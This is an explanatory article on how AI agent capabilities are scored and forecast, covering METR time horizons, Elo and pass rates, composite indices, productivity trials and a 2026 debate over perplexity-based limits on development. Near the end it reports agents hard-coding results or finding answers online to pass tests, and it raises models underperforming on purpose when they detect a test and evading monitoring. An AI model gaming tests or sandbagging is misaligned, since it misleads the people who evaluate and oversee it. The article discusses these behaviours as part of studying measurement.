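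The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every task length and every horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. If METR had instead given the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they really do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

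Another complaint is that the uncertainty ranges are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the ranges for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially. The complaint is fair for short-term trends, but overlapping ranges don't mean the test can't tell such models apart. As with the ECI, comparing the two models directly, here task by task, would be more precise than checking for overlap.

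### Tidy tasks and expensive clocks

METR rejects the inference, which many readers draw from its chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes it too. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to define. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

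METR says its task times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer or a new hire. An employee who knows the code may need far less time. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks taken from METR's own code, so a "two-hour task" could take 12 minutes for the person who would normally do it. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

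Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those of OpenAI's agents on internal research tasks, and 41 times as long as those of Google's agents. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' ECI scores, so errors in that conversion affect the ratios. But the direction of the gap is consistent with what METR says about messy tasks, and a conversion error would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold difference.

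Replacing the tidy tasks with longer and more realistic ones is expensive, because people have to be timed doing them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, before the cost of designing the tasks. Expert guesses are cheaper, but METR already relies on them more for long tasks than for short ones, so the human times are least certain at the lengths that matter most for the newest models.

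METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that METR would have to build longer tasks to keep up with agents. In March, Cotra guessed that agents would have horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year, but doubted that the evaluation team could create tasks long enough to confirm it. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is well below that guess but was measured on a different set of tasks.

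## What a single score leaves out of a benchmark report

A rating and an ordinary benchmark report start from the same record of which tasks an agent completed. Each extra success raises the pass rate by the same amount, but it raises the rating far more when the pass rate is near 0% or 100% than when it is in the middle.

### What one percentage point is worth

If all the tasks are equally hard, the gap in Elo points between an agent and the tasks is:

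gap = 400 × log10(pass rate / (1 − pass rate))

An agent that improves from a 1% to a 2% pass rate slightly more than doubles its odds of success (from 1:99 to 2:98) and gains 122 Elo points. Improving from 50% to 51% raises the odds by only 4% and adds 7 points. An employer with 100 jobs gets one more finished job in either case, so they should look at the pass rate. The Elo gain is a better guide to how much stronger the agent has become, but luck can produce it more easily. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, one lucky success could account for all 122 points.

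The conversion also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half of them are 800 points harder than the other half. Going from 1% to 2% still takes a gain of about 124 points, but going from 50% to 51% now takes 21. An agent at 50% passes most of the easy half and fails most of the hard half, so few tasks are close to its level, and it has to improve more to pass an additional one. Converting a published pass rate into a rating therefore requires some idea of the spread in task difficulty.

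### When nearly everything fails

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for the same agents. Its benchmark has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, each with a finished version by a professional. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. For the Elo score, evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and choose the one closer to something a client would accept. If both are acceptable, they choose the better one. The scale puts the professionals at 1,000. These were the first results, from October 2025:

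| Agent | Automation rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5, command-line scaffold | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| GPT-5, computer-use scaffold | 0.8% | 431 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

Out of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5% is six projects and a rate of 0.8% is two, so these rates barely separate the agents. The Elo scores use every project, including those that both agents failed. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means that evaluators can be expected to prefer its work about 64% of the time.

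The evaluators' comparisons are much steadier than the automation rate, as the two GPT-5 rows show. Changing the scaffold doubled the automation rate from two projects to four, which would be a 122-point difference by the formula above. The two versions were only 5 points apart in the comparisons.

The Elo gap between the agents and the professionals is less reliable. Manus's 491-point deficit implies that it would match or beat the professional on 5.6% of projects, more than twice its actual rate. A higher Elo score also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's work is usable. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. A four-minute video would probably have beaten it in a comparison, but the client would have rejected both.

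The automation rate becomes much more informative once agents complete a sizable share of the projects. If an agent completed 40% of them, the sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way, so a 20-point lead over another agent would be well beyond noise. By the formula, a rise from 2.5% to 40% corresponds to about 566 Elo points, but a client would learn more from hearing that an agent completes two projects in five instead of one in 40.

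However, the grading becomes harder to trust as scores rise. In 2025 the evaluators agreed on 94.4% of their accept-or-reject verdicts, but agreement is easy when almost all the work is bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

Remote Labor Index also reports the dollar value of the projects each agent completed, which neither the automation rate nor the Elo score reflects. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. That is about half its automation rate, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had the same automation rate, but Sonnet's completed projects were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

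### An index that changes its tests

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind GDPval-AA, publishes both a composite index and a continuous scale. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 in October with these weights:

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Change from version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | None |
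| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | New |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | New |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | Revised |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | None |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | Revised |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | Revised |
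| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 5% | None |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | 5% | Weight halved |

Unchanged tests make up only 35% of the new index. The new index also drops three tests that made up 25% of the old one.

Replacing saturated tests keeps the index useful for comparing current models, but it lowers scores even when the models haven't changed. The new physics test started with 70 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that scores 72% on the remaining 40 would score 84% on the original 70 if it also solved the 30 removed questions.

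No single conversion factor can turn version 4.3 scores into version 5 scores, because the new tests reward different abilities from the old ones. Between the two versions, the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, a factor of 1.45. The same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled, from 10 to 20. The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, a factor of 4.

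The version number matters even when the list of tests stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions for 2026. In one, the firm replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests. In another, it raised the time limit on a coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code had been failing.

Combining tests also requires converting Elo scores to the same scale as pass rates. For AA-Briefcase, the firm subtracts 500 from a model's Elo score and divides the result by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 1812 counts as 66%. Every 100 Elo points therefore add 5 percentage points. Under the formula at the start of this section, 100 Elo points add about 14 percentage points around 50% and less than one around 1%. The firm's conversion is a reasonable convention, but a different one would change the index and could reorder nearly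 tied models.

### A scale meant to outlast its tests

These changes are a serious problem for anyone charting scores over several years. Globaia's chart used the Intelligence Index until November 2026. Version 5 of the index rescored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023, and Globaia switched to the ECI.

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to deal with this. The company describes the index as an estimate from item response theory on a scale that stays consistent over time, so that readers can compare models released years apart. Like the ECI, the index accounts for each test's difficulty, so a switch to harder tests needn't lower a model's score.

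The newsletter datamager compares this approach to the SAT, an American university entrance exam whose questions change every year but whose scores stay comparable. The comparison explains the idea well but makes the problem look easier than it is, because the SAT's examiners try to cover much the same material in each new exam. The subject matter of AI tests changes as models improve, for example from exam questions to office projects, so the Progress Index can misstate the pace of progress in the same way as the ECI.

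The Progress Index chart on Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page also omits how much effort each model used, and plots only each model's highest-scoring effort setting. If newer models can use much larger budgets, part of the rise on the chart reflects more spending on each task. A separate chart on the page shows how the cost per task of reaching a given Progress Index level has changed. The two charts are more useful together than alone, because a fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level can't come from spending more.

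### Scaffold, effort and cost

The budget can affect a score more than the choice of model. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 58 at maximum effort. At low effort it scored 35, one point below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at maximum effort and $0.98 at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 55 at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of the cost of the top result. A ranking that lists only names and scores would put Opus 5.5 first and leave out this difference in cost.

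Scaffolds have similar effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, some with more than one scaffold, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On Online Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can use websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the BrowserUse scaffold cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

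Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using one scaffold for every model could decide which company ranks first. Letting each developer choose its own scaffold avoids that problem, but the score then reflects both the model and the engineering around it. A report that names the scaffold at least lets readers see what is being compared.

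Specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software faults and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing research papers, but the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24. For a company that wants one agent for many kinds of work, the general-purpose scaffold's lower score may be more realistic.

Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. They write in their abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The result also looks dated, since the "high" setting gave Claude models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and the 23-point gain for Opus 5.5 suggests that newer models make much better use of a large token budget.

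Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates that token prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

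### Repeated runs and uncertain leads

An average score doesn't show whether an agent is reliable. Suppose two agents average 60%, one by always passing the same 60% of tasks and the other by having a 60% chance on every task. If a task counts only when the agent passes it five times out of five, the first agent scores 60% and the second about 8%. Artificial Analysis uses this stricter rule for a data-analysis test outside its main index. A company that wants to automate a monthly report needs the stricter figure because it has to know whether an agent that succeeds one month will succeed the next.

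Repeating the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few tasks. FrontierCode has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, ahead of three models on 42%. With 132 tasks, the standard error of a score near 46% could be as high as 4 points, so a different selection of equally hard tasks might well have produced a different leader. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the uncertainty, but that requires each model's result on each task, which readers can't recover from an index.

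A model's name may not identify what was tested, either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that resellers may serve compressed versions under the same name. A benchmark report can guard against this by giving the exact release, provider and test date.

### Faulty graders and leaked answers

The program that grades an agent's work can make mistakes, which make the agent's rating inaccurate. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that TAU-bench, a test of customer service, counted empty responses as successes. They estimate that faults in tasks and grading can overstate or understate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent that truly passes 20% of tasks could therefore appear to pass 40%.

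When an agent scores near the top of a test, a few faulty questions can badly distort its rating. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page gives an error rate of 43% for part of the first version of FrontierMath. If 43% of a test's questions are faulty and no agent can get credit for them, an agent that scores 50% has solved about 88% of the sound questions. Rescaling the scores to correct for this, as Epoch does, would raise the agent's rating by about 340 Elo points under the formula above.

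Graders can also be too generous. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, had three agents do 62 investment-research tasks. Programs checked the figures, two AI judges marked the analysis, and experts reviewed large disagreements. The experts' changes lowered all three agents' overall scores. Tian and colleagues also withhold a score until someone has examined the problem when the reference answer or the record of the agent's work is missing. Many benchmarks would record a failure instead, so a broken test would lower the agent's rating.

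Kapoor and colleagues used an AI model to search the records of their runs for such problems. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some successes were suspect too. In eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online, and some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One TAU-bench scaffold contained real examples from the test, so the researchers discarded its results.

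The same records show differences between failures that receive the same score. An agent that declines to book a flight and an agent that books it with the wrong credit card both get zero, although the second has done real damage.

Keeping the tasks private makes leaks less likely. Mazeika and colleagues published only 10 of their 240 projects, and Artificial Analysis says 60% of version 5 relies on private tests or hidden answers. But outsiders can't check private questions for faults, so readers have to trust whoever runs the test.

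Removing benchmarks suspected of contamination can change an estimate of the speed of progress even when it barely changes the ranking of models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one. But the distances between the models changed enough to move the estimated annual price change by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the 0.73 estimated with all the benchmarks.

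### Which report to use

A continuous scale such as the Progress Index or the ECI is best for following the field over several years, provided all the scores come from the same edition. A composite index works well for shortlisting current models, because its weights are public and a reader who cares only about coding can look up the coding scores. An ability profile can also be used for this. When a new test is so hard that almost every agent fails, head-to-head comparisons can show which agent is getting closer to passing, but the pass rate should appear beside them so that readers don't assume the top-ranked agent passed.

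Someone choosing an agent for a particular job needs an ordinary benchmark report on similar tasks, with the scaffold, budget and cost included. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 30% of the tasks and o4-mini 27%, a gap of about 26 Elo points. GPT-5 cost about five times as much to run, so each solved task cost about 4.5 times as much. If a program can check the results, it makes sense to try o4-mini first and use GPT-5 only for the tasks it fails.

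## Whether the scores predict other performance

A company that chooses GPT-5 because it solved 30% of ScienceAgentBench assumes that it will do about as well on the company's own data. Every rating involves a prediction like this, so the fairest test of a rating is whether its predictions come true. The answer depends on whether the rating is used to predict performance on new tasks of the same kind, scores on other benchmarks or results at work.

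### New tasks of the same kind

Ratings and ADeLe's ability profiles both predict best here. The profiles predicted GPT-4o's results on new questions well, but those questions came from the same benchmarks as the old ones. Real tasks may differ from a benchmark's tasks in ways its designers didn't notice.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, tested agents that trace faults in databases. In their main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. Nothing has crashed, but an exchange rate several steps upstream is a day old, and the agent has to find it. The researchers created such faults by damaging a working system, so they know the cause and the trail of evidence that leads to it. They also collected real incidents from public code repositories, choosing cases where the fault occurs before a programmer's fix but not after it.

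Three models finished in the same order on synthetic and real faults, but they scored 0.69, 0.41 and 0.20 on the synthetic faults and 0.97, 0.05 and 0 on the real ones. A buyer could have used the synthetic scores to pick the best model, but one who settled for the second-best, expecting a score of about 0.41, would have got 0.05. Even the matching order is weak evidence that synthetic scores predict real performance, because three models would finish in the same order one time in six by chance.

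DataTrace also records what each agent inspected before it answered. Seven proprietary models found the right cause 48% of the time on average. An average of 18% of each model's correct answers were unsupported, meaning the agent had inspected less than half of the trail. Some of these unsupported answers may be sound, since the grader recognises only one trail per fault. But a lucky guess raises the score as much as a sound diagnosis, and the agent is less likely to repeat it on the next fault.

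Kwok and colleagues apply the same standard in an Elo-type rating, in which the agent plays against a generator that invents faults. The agent wins only if its answer is correct and supported. A rating below 1500 means the agent is losing to the current generator. The rating is useful for training, but it can't predict how many faults the agent would find in a fixed set, because the generator keeps changing.

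### A forecast for early 2026

A single number can also predict scores on benchmarks that weren't used to calculate it, as Zhu found by hiding one benchmark at a time. Predicting the scores of future models is harder.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. Each starts from either a release date or the computing power used in training. Two methods go straight from there to a benchmark score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either a model's Chatbot Arena Elo or its first principal component across several benchmarks, and then convert that into a score:

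ability = c × (date or log of compute) + d

benchmark score = σ(e × ability + f)

Here c, d, e and f are numbers fitted to past models, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Rasch and Epoch use.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. This table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, in percentage points:

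| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Arena Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The general measures improved the predictions in three cases out of four, but the errors are noisy because few models counted as the best of their time. In a separate test on all the models, with abilities already known, the typical error was 6.8 points with the first component, 8.0 with Elo, and 14.6 with the release date alone.

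To forecast agents' performance, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo, because almost every public model had an Arena rating. They made two forecasts of the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. The first was 54% or 55% (the paper gives both figures) for a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The second was 85% or 87%, based on the best published scores, which often came from scaffolds built for the benchmark.

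In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80.9%. With mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers little more than a command line, the same model passed about 74%. The forecast for strong scaffolds was 4 to 6 points too high, which is well within the method's usual error. The forecast for simple scaffolds was about 20 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues anticipated a likely explanation for the larger miss. They warned that their method ignored models' growing use of computing power when answering and might be too conservative. In early 2025, models run with a simple scaffold also had a small budget for thinking. Newer models can reason at length within any scaffold, so they need less help from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one, a gap of 29 points. For Opus 4.5 the gap was about 7 points, though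 the limits on its runs were different.

The forecast for strong scaffolds may have been slightly too high because it assumed that a perfect agent could score 100%, which isn't possible if some tasks are faulty. This is still a respectable result for a forecast made nearly a year ahead with a straight line and an S-curve. But it covered only one benchmark, and its success depended on knowing which scaffolds people would use. Its Elo values also refer to the Arena pool of early 2025, so nobody could check the intermediate step by looking up the same models' ratings a year later.

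### Skilled programmers with and without AI

SWE-bench scores and time horizons measure what an agent does alone, but most programmers use AI as an assistant. METR studied AI assistance in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

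The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. At the time of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour and scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's index.

The two results are compatible. A time horizon compares an agent with a skilled newcomer to the project, but these developers already knew their projects well. They also had to check the AI's work and fit it into a large codebase with its own conventions. Still, someone who had seen only the horizon would probably have predicted a speed-up, as the developers did.

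METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Over roughly the same period, the best time horizons rose from about one hour to between two and five hours. Both time estimates moved in the direction that longer horizons would suggest, but both intervals include zero.

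These later figures probably understate how much AI helps developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those people gain the most from it, the study missed the largest speed-ups. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. Time was also hard to measure because some developers ran several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks during the same hour, it isn't clear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

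A more recent pilot avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

On Arena's September list, Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by a single point. Arena's voters mostly ask short questions, and for those the choice between the two models may hardly matter. The pilot used one task with a numerical result, so the factor of 1.8 may not apply to other research. Still, it shows that a near tie in one pool can be a poor guide to another kind of work.

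In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to firms' output. They examined 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted the tools at different times. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed changes.

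Suppose a software change takes 100 hours, 40 for writing the code and 60 for everything else. If an agent doubles the speed of coding, the total falls to 80 hours and the team can finish 25% more changes. If reviewing the agent's code takes an extra 10 hours, the total is 90 and the gain is only 11%. A better score on a coding benchmark therefore predicts coding time much better than it predicts total time. Tests of complete jobs, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, avoid part of this problem, but they still leave out the rest of the firm's work.

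### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026 AI companies began to discuss using such scores to limit how fast they develop AI. A score used this way has to meet stricter requirements than a leaderboard score, because it has to track dangerous abilities in models that don't exist yet, and companies would have a reason to make it look low.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a measure from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, is the average of −log(probability given to the correct token). Lower values of either mean better predictions.

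Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that intelligence comes mainly from this stage and that other methods harness it. Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has advantages for this purpose, since a developer can measure it before the later stages of training and it doesn't reach 100% as benchmark scores do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

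*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but the number doesn't indicate which abilities those will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

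Loss and the capability indices also show progress speeding up at different times. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although Epoch found that the ECI began to rise faster in 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change in trend at that point, and other ways of fitting the loss trend give a four- to tenfold acceleration.

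METR researchers suggest that benchmark scores depend on both how good the pretrained model is and how well it uses extra output tokens to reason. OpenAI's models improved in each at different times. This explanation fits the dates well, though the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis. If they are right, a regulator who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and one who watched only the ECI would have seen nothing unusual in early 2026.

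### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026. The main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
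| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's values can't be compared with OpenAI's. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index.

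This is a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's actual proposal, which combines loss with other measurements. The AECI is also a private index, so outsiders can't check its scores, and the sizes of the gaps between scores are uncertain. But no reasonable change to the scale would put o3 below GPT-4.5, since that would require changing their order.

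Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress if companies kept improving everything else. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI from that perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models.

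At those rates, two years would add about 14 points under a fixed limit, compared with 27 without one. Halving the pace might still be worthwhile, as Ivanov says. The estimate uses the release date as a proxy for every improvement outside pretraining, including any tuning to the benchmarks. It also comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would presumably move people and computing power to reinforcement learning, which could speed up progress at fixed perplexity. The largest closed models may also behave differently.

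Toby Ord had suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artefact of the measurement, since OpenAI tested its models on code and recent models train more heavily on code. That objection looks weaker now that Ivanov has found much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other data, at least for open-weight models.

### How companies could game a limit

If there were a limit on how well models could score, companies would want their models to look weak rather than strong, as they do on a leaderboard, and perplexity makes that easy. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and some common symbol makes up one token in 100. The model normally gives the symbol a 50% chance where it appears. If the developer trains the model to give it a one-in-a-million chance instead, each appearance adds about 13 to the loss, or 0.13 averaged over all tokens. The model's log-perplexity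 rises to 0.89, nearly back to GPT-4's level, although the model has lost little except the ability to use one symbol.

An inspector would spot such a crude trick, but Kaplan worries that subtler changes to the training or the test format could have the same effect at almost no cost. Even when no one is cheating, a common limit is hard to define because companies divide text into tokens in different ways and train on different data.

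A limit would also change where companies put their effort. Kaplan expects more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Anthropic also worries that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit rose, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

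A capability index would count the gains from reinforcement learning, but companies could game it too. They could test a model with a poor scaffold or a small budget, either of which can lower its score a lot. A model might also do worse on purpose if it detected the test. And companies can't score a model until it has had enough training to take the tests, when they may already be using it.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to hold all three down at once than to raise its model's perplexity. The third is closest to what a limit is meant to control, but it is the hardest to measure because it requires estimating how fast the researchers would work without AI, and METR has already found that many developers are unwilling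 to work without it.
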